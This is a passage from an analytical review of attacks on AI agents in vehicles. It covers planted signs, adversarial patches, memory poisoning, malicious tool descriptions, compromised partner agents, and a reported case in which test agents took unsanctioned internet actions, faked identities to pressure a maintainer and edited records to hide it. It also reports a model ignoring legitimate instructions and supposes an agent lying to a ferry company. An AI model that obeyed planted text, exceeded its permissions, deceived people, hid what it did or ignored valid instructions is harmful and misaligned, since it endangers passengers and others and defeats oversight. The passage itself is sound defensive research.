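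Eslami and Yu's results don't account for likelihood at all. *MATRA* (2026) shows one way to include it when assessing the risks of a particular agent. An assessor first rates the impact of harm to whatever needs protecting, then estimates how likely that harm is in the system at hand. The estimate uses attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. It's hard to predict how including likelihood would change Eslami and Yu's results. Risk might rise more steeply with agency, because an agent that reads web pages and messages gives attackers more opportunities. Threats that require rare access to the vehicle's own software might become less prominent.

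Scores for fully manual and fully autonomous vehicles also leave out cars that do part of the driving while a person supervises or waits to take over. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, counts the handover to a person among the factors that determine the remaining risk in automated driving. The scores can't show what happens if an attack occurs during that handover.

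Eslami and Yu assigned the scores using their own judgement and don't explain individual ratings, so small differences between totals mean little. The ratings are more useful as a list of what an engineer should examine first in a given vehicle. The general trend doesn't depend on the numbers, because an agent with memory, tools and partners has more parts that an attacker can corrupt. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA similarly defines levels of autonomy for agents and ties the required safeguards to them.

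### When autonomy lowers the risk

A matrix of attacks doesn't measure the benefits of automation in ordinary traffic. An automated driver doesn't get tired, drunk or distracted by a phone, as people sometimes do, although it makes mistakes of its own. If automation prevents more crashes than attackers cause, a self-driving car could be safer overall even if each attack on it is more serious. Finding out whether it does would require data on crash rates, which Eslami and Yu didn't study.

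Automation also removes the driver as a target. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* lists driver distraction as a severe consequence of manipulating an in-car assistant. An attacker who makes the assistant talk at a busy junction, or announce a hazard that isn't there, relies on distracting or misleading a human driver. In a robotaxi, the same attack may only annoy or frighten a passenger, and the lingering distraction that Strayer and colleagues measured would matter little for road safety.

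Eslami and Yu hardly reflect this in their ratings. They rate the safety impact of overwhelming the human as medium at both medium and high agency, with or without a driver, although it would presumably be lower without one. The total is lower without a driver only because the persistence rating is. Human manipulation also keeps the same safety rating when the driving is automated. This is partly justified, because a manipulated passenger can still change the destination, pay a fraudulent bill or step into traffic in response to a false fire warning, but she can't swerve the vehicle as a driver could.

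This protection is incomplete at SAE levels 2 and 3 because it requires that the person have no driving to do. An attacker who distracts her just before she has to take over driving could do more harm than one who distracts a driver already steering, because she also has to work out what is happening on the road.

Greater agency could sometimes improve security too. An agent that compares a reported road closure with several other sources might reject a forgery that a simple navigation program would accept. But using more sources would also give attackers more places to plant false information, so the benefit depends on how well the agent compares them. Eslami and Yu suggest that a vehicle could lower its agency when it is under threat or partly faulty, but they note that an attacker could provoke this response to make the vehicle perform worse.

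Even if automation makes crashes rarer, it may allow a single cause to affect many more cars. A tired driver endangers the people around one car, but if a manufacturer installs the same agent in every car, an attack that works on one may work on many within the same hour. A low crash rate over several years without a major attack would be weak evidence against that possibility, because it would mostly reflect days without attacks.

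## Instructions planted in what the vehicle sees

An attacker can target many vehicles with a single sign, because every passing camera will capture it. The attacker needs no account, radio or contact with any vehicle. The sign's effect depends on the software that processes the image. A vision-language model can mistake text on the sign for an instruction to follow, a vulnerability that older camera software doesn't have.

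### Stickers, patches and words

The simplest camera attack alters an object so that software misclassifies it. Eykholt and colleagues did this in 2018 by putting stickers on traffic signs. An image classifier computes a category from an image's pixels, and the attacker looks for a change that a person would dismiss as dirt or graffiti but that produces the wrong category.

In a printed patch attack, the attacker prints a pattern that means nothing to a person and places it in the scene but not on the object itself, such as on an advertising panel, to disturb how the software interprets everything around the patch.

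In visual prompt injection, an attacker places readable words in the camera's view, such as a sign telling cars to drive on while people are crossing. A conventional traffic-sign detector matches what it sees to a fixed list of signs. A handwritten sentence isn't on that list, so its meaning has no effect. A vision-language model converts the picture and the developer's written question into the same internal form and uses both to produce its answer, so a sentence in the picture can influence the answer much as a sentence in the question would.

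Stickers and patches can also fool a vision-language model, but they exploit learned pixel patterns, which simpler camera software relies on too. Planted instructions work only on a model that can interpret language.

### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested planted words on drones and cars. In the study, the attacker can place a sign where the camera will see it, such as on a rooftop they own or on a portable display that they blank afterwards. They can also send test images to the same AI model beforehand, and they know the vehicle's task and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They can't touch the vehicle, alter the camera feed or break into the software.

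A plain sign often fails. In one example, a sign telling a car to proceed had no effect, but the same word in different colours worked. Burbano and colleagues therefore used a language model to propose short phrases, and a search program to look for the combination of phrase and colours that worked best across many images of a scene. Using many images matters because an attacker can't know the exact angle and distance from which a camera will capture the sign.

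They tried this on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing uses the model to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the attacker wants it to land on the crowded one. The second uses DriveLM, a research driving system that gives a model images from six cameras and a series of questions, ending with what the car should do. A typical scene has pedestrians crossing in front of a stationary car. The third uses CloudTrack, which helps a drone find an object from a description, in this case a particular police department's patrol car. The attacker wants the drone to follow a decoy.

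An attack counted as successful if the model gave the specific answer the attacker wanted, and the success rate is the share of images on which it did. For comparison, Burbano and colleagues ran SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs planted text for one image at a time. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o were:

| Task | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
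| Driving (DriveLM) | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Aerial tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for aerial tracking, but its results table lists 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for the other model, InternVL2.5, and its conclusion gives "up to 93%". The lower figures are safer to use.

With GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on images that the search had not used. On new images, InternVL2.5, a smaller model with openly available weights, gave the attacker's answer less often, at 52% for landing, 51% for driving and 67% for tracking. These rates overstate the effect of the signs, because InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer with no sign present. In the driving task it did so 33% of the time, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's greater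 ability to read text. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read text can make it easier to attack.

In the drone landing attack, wording mattered more than appearance, but neither was reliable alone. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with optimised colours and poorly chosen words, 26% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 73% with well-chosen words in optimised colours.

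"Command hijacking", the paper's name for the attack, doesn't quite fit all of these examples, because some contained no command. The words on the decoy car were a false label, and those on one of the rooftop signs were only a claim that the roof was safe. A model trained to refuse every command that appears in an image might still be misled by a false statement.

Most of these figures come from separate images, but Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone acted on the model's answer. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs, even as the lighting and its height and viewing angle changed.

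Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robotic car. A second robotic car blocked its path, so the correct output was to stop. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 87.8% of tests with the sign on the blocking car, 92.5% with the sign beside the path, and 4.3% without a sign. InternVL2.5 was again less susceptible, with corresponding rates of 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. The researchers describe evaluating photographs taken from the car's position in varied lighting, so these are rates of wrong outputs, not collisions.

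In one of these tests, GPT-4o wrote that there was a car in the way and that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily show how it reached its answer. But if this one is roughly accurate, GPT-4o had the information it needed, and a better camera would not have helped.

### Attacks without access to the target

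The CHAI attacker knows a lot about the target, but Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows much less. This attacker can't query the deployed system and doesn't know what its user has asked, but does know its public name. The planted text addresses the system by that name because, in a small preliminary test, all four models followed instructions that named them, while only two followed the same instructions without a name. Ling and colleagues chose the wording offline, favouring phrases that another model could read reliably, and put it on ordinary objects such as paper bags and posters.

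Ling and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, in simulated streets and interiors. Most attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the planted text in only 16 to 35% of cases, which they attributed to its weaker ability to read text. In a navigation task on a small ground vehicle, the attack success rate ranged from 80 to 98% across six models.

The attack's success rate fell from 81–99% at one metre, depending on the model, to 5–36% at five metres. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second. Bigger lettering would extend the range but make the sign more conspicuous. From an angle of 60 degrees, the attack succeeded in at most 31% of real-world tests, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to changes of viewpoint.

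Their measure can also overstate the attacker's success. It counts an attack as successful whenever the word the attacker wanted appears in the model's output. That is reasonable in the navigation task, where the model has to choose from a short list of actions. But in a free-text answer, a model that quoted the sign and then rejected its instruction would still count as fooled.

Both studies found that GPT-4o can follow planted instructions in languages other than English. Burbano and colleagues showed that it obeyed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could help an attacker avoid the notice of English-speaking passers-by. Ling and colleagues found GPT-4o nearly as susceptible in Chinese, French and Spanish as in English. With GPT-4 Turbo, however, the attack's success rate fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the other three languages.

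### Patches and camouflage against driving models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested patches without readable words on three research models built for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They ran two scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. In one, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a one-metre-square patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard is meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

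With a patch, the models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5 to 76.0% of video frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without one. The patches also changed how the models described the scene. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without a patch and in 21% with one. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames with a patch but recommended accelerating in 68%, so it did both in at least 16%. GPT-4o made a similar mistake with the robotic car when it described the danger and then recommended driving into it.

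The paper's ranking of the models is unreliable. Its discussion describes OmniDrive as consistently the most vulnerable, but OmniDrive has the lowest overall rate in the results table, and only 2.5 percentage points separate all three models. The claims about duration should also be treated with caution. Fernandez and colleagues report that the attacks lasted six to eight consecutive frames, taken half a second apart, and conclude that a car couldn't protect itself by waiting until several frames gave the same result. But at the stated 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres from first sight of the billboard in about 3.4 seconds, which is time for only seven frames, fewer than the average of 7.8 reported for LeapVAD in that scenario.

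The disagreement with Burbano and colleagues is much larger. They found that patches worked poorly on the drone landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64%, far too large to be practical, succeeded 40%. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning made it harder to mislead with a patch. The studies also used different models, tasks and patch designs. Fernandez and colleagues optimized their patch to move the model's whole answer closer in meaning to a target sentence, while Burbano and colleagues targeted only the final choice. Neither team tried the other's set-up, so it is unclear whether words are generally more effective than patches.

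An attacker can also cover a whole car with a pattern. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed such a pattern and tested it in simulation on Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving. It made Dolphins fail on 78% of questions about what to do next, 56% of those about what would happen and 28% of those about what was in the scene. A random pattern caused no failures. The design relied on measurements from inside a model, which an attacker couldn't make on a proprietary system.

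Attackers who lack that access could design a patch on a public model and hope that it works on others. In a second study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that patches kept 73 to 91% of their effectiveness when moved between the same three driving models. By contrast, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found almost no transfer for a related attack that adds faint noise to an entire image. The noise misled Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was made for, up to 94% of the time, but misled InternVL3 at most 14% of the time and GPT-4o at most 1.3%. Visible patches may transfer better than faint noise. The driving models may also have more in common, and Fernandez and colleagues point to similarities in how they encode images.

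An attacker can avoid much of this problem by using words. If an unknown model can read English, the attacker doesn't need to discover which pattern of pixels disturbs it. This is why Ling and colleagues could succeed without querying the deployed system.

### Real signs and false signs

A vehicle that ignored all text would be immune to planted words, but it would also drive past a real "Road Closed" sign. Legitimate signs can be temporary, handwritten or held by a road worker, and nothing in the camera's image proves who put a sign there or why. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle on a public street has to respond to strangers, whereas a household device could accept instructions from family members only.

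Chang and colleagues call this problem "trust boundary confusion" and measured both sides of it. They gave seven models a user's instruction together with an image containing planted text, which was either helpful or misleading. In a picture-editing task, for example, the helpful text might be a copyright notice and the misleading text an order to make a different edit. In a robot task, the helpful text might warn that a microwave was out of use. The text counted as followed if it moved the model's plan closer to what the text called for than to what the user had asked for. An ideal model would follow all the helpful text and none of the misleading text. One of their comparisons gives these rates for models without added defences:

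| Model | Helpful text followed | Misleading text followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Three smaller open models | 2–5% | 0–3% |

GPT-5 resisted every misleading instruction but also disregarded nearly all the useful ones. It did well in a separate reading test, so a failure to read the instructions doesn't explain this. A car that behaved this way would be safe from false signs, but it would be dangerous because it could also ignore real ones. Chang and colleagues also write that most models were more susceptible to misleading text than to helpful text, especially in the robot task, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that pattern in this table.

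The gap between GPT-4o's 8% and the rates above 70% in the CHAI experiments is probably due in part to what the model was asked. Burbano and colleagues asked it what the vehicle should do, so the sign had to outweigh only the rest of the scene. Chang and colleagues gave it an explicit user instruction, which the planted text had to override. Their basic text was also plain white lettering in a corner of the image, and they did not search for better wording or colours. When they added phrases meant to cancel the user's request, the average success of misleading text against GPT-4o rose to 29%, and to 51% for text that tried to switch the model to a different task.

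Their driving examples show both errors. In one edited street photograph, the user told the model to drive ahead, but it turned right because a billboard carried an instruction to do so. In another, the user told the model to drive forward, and it did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. These single cases don't establish how often either error occurs, but they show that a model can rely too much or too little on text in the scene, even within the same task.

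A convincing fake "Road Closed" sign would fool a human driver too, because nothing in the image shows that the council didn't put it there. To detect the fake, the vehicle would need outside information, such as a list of current roadworks. A sign that tells a car to proceed while people are on the crossing is easier to reject, because the people are visible in the same image. Nearly any human driver would ignore it. The CHAI results are alarming mainly because they involve signs of this second kind, where the model could have rejected the text by giving more weight to the people or the obstacle.

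Obeying a false permission to go can kill someone, whereas obeying a false road closure usually causes a detour or a delay, though an attacker could use one to stop a car in a chosen place. A vehicle could therefore require more evidence to act on text that would make it less cautious than on text that would make it more cautious. It would still be vulnerable to nuisance attacks, and a needless stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

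Ling and colleagues found that masking all the text in an image gave the strongest protection of the methods they tried, but it also removed the signs that a vehicle needs. More selective defences try to classify each piece of text by its purpose.

### From test images to traffic

The physical tests in these six studies used small robotic vehicles and a robot arm, and the other tests used simulators, photographs or edited images. None used a production robotaxi. Because it is unclear how much the vision-language model in Waymo's taxis can affect their driving, the success rates can't be converted into a risk for passengers.

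It is also uncertain how much an attacker would know about the vehicle's system prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that system prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. That may be true of drones that run on an off-the-shelf model, but it is less obviously true of a robotaxi company's private software. Ling and colleagues' attack doesn't require knowing the prompt, but they wrote the test vehicle's instructions themselves, and the planted text used the name those instructions gave the vehicle. A driving model with no name in its instructions might respond differently.

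Most of the tests also evaluate one decision at a time. A moving car makes many, and a sign that is illegible at 40 metres but readable at ten may influence only the last few. A single wrong decision is more serious for a drone choosing where to land, since it may not get another chance. The tests also measure outputs before any separate braking system or safety check could reject them. A check like the one in Eslami and Yu's design should stop a car from driving into a visible obstacle, but it probably wouldn't stop a drone from following the wrong car.

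The tested models are old, so it is hard to say how current ones would behave. The CHAI experiments and those of Ling and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. The newest model in any of the six studies is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 ignored the planted text, which might mean that newer models are harder to hijack. But Chang and colleagues tested their stronger wording only on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, and none of the studies ran a CHAI-style search against GPT-5. GPT-5 may also have ignored the text because it had an explicit user instruction to follow. When a drone's model is asked which roof is safe, it has no such instruction.

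## Corrupted memory, goals and tools in the vehicle's own agent

A false statement saved in the memory of a vehicle's agent can affect trips weeks later, whereas a planted sign can mislead the vehicle only while a camera can see it. An attacker can also tamper with the agent's tools or shift its goals, again without touching the sensors or brakes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, places memory poisoning and tool misuse in the outermost layer of a machine's abilities. Errors from the inner layers can also spread to this layer, for example when an agent saves what it misread on a sign.

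### How a false memory reaches the road

Suppose an attacker wants a particular car to drive too slowly. He sends its owner a calendar invitation disguised as a garage's service reminder, with a note that the car should stay below about 45 km/h because of a minor fault. The owner ignores it, but her car's agent reads her calendar to plan trips, so it processes the invitation anyway.

What the agent stores depends on its design. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes assistants that save messages word for word, others that save a summary, and others that extract separate facts. Any of these can preserve the claim about the speed. A summary might make it more convincing, because it can omit the unfamiliar sender and leave only a short statement about the car.

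At first the note has no effect. An agent's memory may hold thousands of entries, and its software adds only a few to the model's context window for each request. The car drives normally until the software selects this note, so an engineer who examined the car's behaviour in the days after the invitation arrived would find nothing wrong.

To pick entries, agents commonly use an embedding model, a program that converts a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If E(q) is the list for the driver's request and E(k) the list for a stored entry, the software can compare them by the cosine of the angle between them:

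similarity = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

A value near 1 means the passages are close in meaning, and the software retrieves the entries with the highest values. When the owner says she is late and has to get to the station quickly, a note about how fast the car may go is likely to have a high value.

In Eslami and Yu's design, the Personal Agent now combines the request and the note into a goal of reaching the station soon while staying below 45 km/h. The goal is wrong, but the reasoning is sound, since a careful agent should slow down if the car has a fault. The Driving Strategy Agent works from this goal and proposes a target speed of perhaps 40 km/h. The plan passes the safety check because a low speed breaks none of the rules. Someone who saw only the final plan couldn't distinguish it from the plan of a car with a real fault.

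The agent might then save a record of the trip, including the low speed and the reason for it. This record would be a second entry containing the false claim, written in the agent's own words. Deleting the invitation would remove neither entry.

### The 45 km/h test

Eslami and Yu tested the later part of this sequence. They put a note into the Personal Agent's long-term memory saying that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. They ran eight driving scenarios, some urgent and some routine, with the language model Llama 3.1. The note lowered the target speeds from 80 to 90 km/h to 30 to 60 km/h, and the safety check approved the lower speeds. In one scenario, the target fell from 80 to 40 km/h although the driver wanted the same thing.

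The top of that range, 60 km/h, is well above the limit in the note, so the note seems to have influenced the model strongly without acting as a fixed cap. An attacker could slow the car this way but probably couldn't make it drive at an exact speed.

Eslami and Yu describe the reduced speeds as physically safe. That is true on a quiet street, but a car doing 40 km/h on a motorway risks being hit from behind. The harm could therefore be worse than a late arrival, even though the car never breaks a rule about acceleration or distance.

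The test's eight scenarios are too few to estimate how often such a note would work, and it was an easy case because the note was about speed and the test measured speed. No vehicle took part, so the test can't show whether a passenger would notice and object. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might question the note or ask the driver about it. Most importantly, Eslami and Yu wrote the note into the memory themselves, so they didn't show that an attacker could get it there.

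### What access an attacker needs

Early research on this question assumed that the attacker had a good deal of access. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three agents, including Agent-Driver, a research system in which a language model plans a car's path using a memory of about 23,000 driving experiences. They added 20 false experiences to this memory, fewer than one in a thousand. Each combined an ordinary driving situation with a short trigger phrase and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop.

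When a later request contained the trigger, Agent-Driver retrieved only false experiences in 78 to 84% of tests, depending on the model and retrieval method. Without the trigger, the agent's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, so routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, but that figure matches the retrieval rate. The intended final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 55 to 60% of the driving tests. Even this may overstate the role of memory, because a rival method produced the final effect in 37 to 43% of tests, although the agent retrieved only false experiences in 13 to 32%. The agent might have retrieved a mixture of true and false experiences in some of these cases, or the trigger phrase alone may have disrupted its planning.

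In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker must be able to write to part of the agent's memory, get the trigger into a later request, and know the embedding model, though triggers often worked on other embedding models too. Write access is plausible if an outside company hosts the memory or the agent learns from public web pages, but less plausible if the memory is a carmaker's private store.

Newer memory systems are also harder to poison in this way because they select and rewrite what they save. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) adapted the AgentPoison attack for an attacker who can only talk to the agent. The adapted attack succeeded in 43 to 72% of tests when the agent stored text unchanged. On three systems that select and rewrite what they save, it succeeded in 6 to 31% of tests on one and at most 2% on the other two. These systems tended to discard the trigger as noise, reword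 it, or store it separately from the false claim.

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that survives rewriting. It joins the trigger and the claim in one natural statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, which a summary is likely to keep. The attack succeeded in 77 to 95% of tests on the same three systems, with one false entry among 2,000 genuine ones. It also worked with recent models, succeeding in 85% of tests with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the systems.

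This attacker only has to talk to an agent that shares one memory among several users, or supply a document that the victim's agent will read. The first method could 

work on a hire car that kept one memory for all its customers. The trigger still has to appear in a later request, and the tested agents handled personal, medical and financial questions, not driving.

Torres and colleagues developed an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker has no direct access to the agent or its memory and only sends emails or calendar invitations. Each message contains false information on a subject the user is likely to raise, such as a colleague's new email address, and the agent retrieves it when the user makes an ordinary request. They tested 16 scenarios five times each on office assistants with five memory designs and four models. The assistants stored the false information in about 98% of cases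 and acted on it in about 60%. The 60% figure appears to count only cases in which the assistant had retrieved the information, so the overall success rate may be lower.

The messages didn't have to sound like commands. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the messages worded as instructions but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. Memory design made more difference. An assistant that treated its memories as examples of past attempts rather than established facts was the least vulnerable overall, with rates between 28 and 63%.

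Of the four models, a small version of Llama 3.1 acted on the false memories least often. Torres and colleagues saw higher rates with the newer GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, partly because Llama sometimes failed at the task altogether. Still, the age of Eslami and Yu's model is a weak reason to expect current models to ignore the 45 km/h note.

| Study | Access needed to plant the memory | What brings it back | Agents tested |
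|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami and Yu | Direct write access (assumed) | A request that affects speed | Two-agent vehicle design, without a car |
| Chen and colleagues | Write access to part of the memory | A trigger phrase in a later request | A research driving agent and two others |
| Wang and colleagues | A conversation with a shared agent, or a document it reads | A trigger phrase in a later request | Personal, medical and financial agents |
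| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | An ordinary request on the same subject | Office assistants |

The studies that assume the attacker has the least access are the least related to vehicles. None traces a false memory from an outside message to its effect on a moving car. The risk depends largely on whether a car's assistant saves what it reads in messages. An assistant that saved only what the driver said aloud would resist the calendar invitation attack, though a passenger could still mislead it.

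However, an attacker may find it easier to get a false memory retrieved in a car than in an office assistant. A driver makes much the same few requests every day, while an office worker asks about many subjects. A false note about speed or the usual charging station would be relevant to a large share of the driver's requests, so it wouldn't need a trigger to be retrieved.

### Tools, borrowed authority and shifted goals

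An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, which an attacker can write. Long and Li (2025), in *FuncPoison*, exploited this in two research driving systems, one of them Agent-Driver. These systems call software functions to get information such as the positions of nearby objects. Long and Li added false functions to the library, with descriptions written so that the model would prefer them. A false function could report a clear road when there was an obstacle ahead, and the rest of the system would plan as if the road were clear. This goes further than tricking an agent into misusing a genuine tool, because the tool itself is malicious.

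An attack counted as successful if the planned path hit something or strayed too far from the path a human driver had taken. With the distance limit set at 3 (presumably metres), Agent-Driver failed this test in 15.5% of cases without an attack and 86.3% with one. With a limit of 6, the figure rose from 2.5% to 82.3%. The other system, AgentThink, gave similar results.

Nearly all the successful attacks produced wrong paths that hit nothing, since Agent-Driver's collision rate rose from 0.25 to 4.58, evidently in per cent. The tests used recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, in which other road users couldn't react to the car, and Agent-Driver ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The attacker has to alter the function library, perhaps through a compromised supplier, which is much harder than sending a calendar invitation. Someone with such access to a car's software may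 have simpler ways to cause harm.

An agent can also give a message more authority than its sender has. For example, a delivery company might set route restrictions for its vans, such as keeping tall ones away from a low bridge, while customers can only leave notes about their parcels. One customer writes that vans must not use the ring road. The van's Personal Agent summarises the note along with the day's other restrictions but leaves out who wrote it, so the Driving Strategy Agent treats it as a company rule. The van then spends an hour in side streets. The customer has changed its route without stealing a password. Eslami and Yu describe this type of failure under privilege compromise, but they didn't test it.

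A shifted goal can be harder to spot, because the agent may be using genuine tools with the right permissions. Suppose a woman asks her self-driving electric car to get her to a hospital appointment by ten. While checking the battery, the agent reads a charging company's web page, which falsely claims this model needs to stop for battery conditioning in cold weather. The agent adds protecting the battery to its goals. It takes a slower route to save energy, then stops at that company's station, and she arrives at half past ten. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so the mistake becomes obvious only when someone compares the plan with her original request.

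Eslami and Yu point out that a goal can also drift because a request was ambiguous or the agent reasoned badly, so the same late arrival can happen without an attacker.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The most serious recent evidence of agents exceeding their instructions comes from cyber security tests, not vehicles. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents using seven different models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models were not set up as they are for the public. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic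 models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day in August.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and none occurred in the remaining 44 runs. These shares are not reliable failure rates, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

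In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. According to AISI, it kept searching for ways to complete a hard task, and some of those it found involved deception. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation. The instructions also didn't rule out targeting outsiders. AISI can't yet say how far the agent's behaviour depended on treating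 the situation as fictional.

These causes could easily arise in transport. Passengers often request journeys that become impossible, for example when a road closes or a ferry is full but the passenger still wants to arrive by nine. An agent with messaging and booking tools might keep looking for a solution and falsely tell the ferry company that the passenger has a medical emergency. The car would still drive normally, and the developer might never have thought to forbid the lie.

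In the AISI case, a maintainer read the code before it could take effect. A vehicle might lack this protection, because under agentic control no person approves each action. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and a fleet could complete thousands of trips in that time.

We can infer little about vehicles from this frequency. AISI's agents had the task of breaking into systems, so further hacking was a much smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent planning a journey. They also had open-ended tools, whereas an in-car assistant with a fixed list of functions can't create a fake account on a website, however persistently it pursues its goal. The closest evidence from a car is far milder. In the simulated defrosting test that Wu, Zhang and colleagues described, GPT-5.5 went ahead without a step that its rules required.

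The AISI findings are more relevant to the agent's dealings with the outside world, such as bookings, messages and remote commands, than to its driving. The incident provides no evidence about steering or braking. A manoeuvre that exceeded the agent's instructions would still have to pass the safety check, and a decision about changing lanes does not involve hours of effort. The closest match in transport is probably an agent in a fleet control centre, which might work on one problem for hours with internet access and authority over many vehicles.

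## Attacks by and through other AI agents

A car's assistant may work with agents that other organizations run, such as a restaurant's booking agent or a city's traffic agent. An attacker who takes control of one of these agents can send messages to every vehicle that deals with it. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because the messages come from the real agent.

### A compromised partner service

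Suppose a driver asks her car's AI assistant to book a table at a restaurant. The assistant contacts the restaurant's booking agent, which an attacker controls. The agent replies that a table is free, but the attacker has added a sentence claiming that the restaurant needs the guest's location and phone number to hold it. The assistant's program puts the whole reply into the model's context window, where the model may treat the added sentence as part of the driver's request. If the assistant can read the car's position and send messages, it may send both details to the attacker.

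A compromised traffic agent could falsely report that a tunnel is closed. The report contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would probably let it through. A similar check missed nearly all the hostile messages that Torres and colleagues worded as facts or polite requests.

Agents from different companies need a common format for these exchanges. One is the Agent-to-Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. The first stable specification, version 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists signed agent cards among the protocol's features. The signature lets a receiving agent verify cryptographically which agent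 it is dealing with.

A message can have a valid signature even if an attacker has taken over the agent that sent it or its content is false. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* explains that A2A secures the connection and authenticates the sender but leaves all checking of content to the receiver. A message can carry free text, files, web addresses or data fields with arbitrary content, and even names and status notes accept any text. The protocol also doesn't distinguish a person's instructions from an agent's, so both enter the context window with equal standing. The paper suggests that structured data fields could be more dangerous than free text, because developers may skip checks they would apply to text typed by a user.

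The paper appeared a month before version 1.0, so details of the format may have changed, but the receiver is probably still responsible for content. Microsoft (2026), comparing version 1.0 with the 0.3 draft, highlights stability, identity verification and support for large organisations, none of which would detect a false statement from a genuine partner.

### What AgentHeLLM protects

The same paper introduces AgentHeLLM, a method from researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich for finding such attacks at the design stage. It adapts the formal risk analysis that carmakers use for conventional electronics. Its central idea is to list what needs protecting separately from the ways an attacker could harm it.

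The paper criticises OWASP's threat list for mixing attack methods with harms. "Memory poisoning", for example, is a method. A poisoned memory could leak a driver's location, frighten her or bias the recommendations she gets, and an engineer who thinks only about the memory may overlook some of these harms. The criticism is fair, although the paper describes OWASP's list inaccurately. It counts ten categories, but OWASP's guide has at least fifteen, and sensitive information disclosure, which the paper gives as an example, isn't among them.

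AgentHeLLM starts from four groups of possible victims:

- the driver and passengers
- people and organisations that an attacker can reach through the driver's identity, such as her contacts
- other road users and infrastructure
- the carmaker and its service providers

For the driver and passengers, it defines seven categories of what an attack could damage, inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The paper gives an example of each:

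| What needs protecting | Example of an attack |
|---|---|
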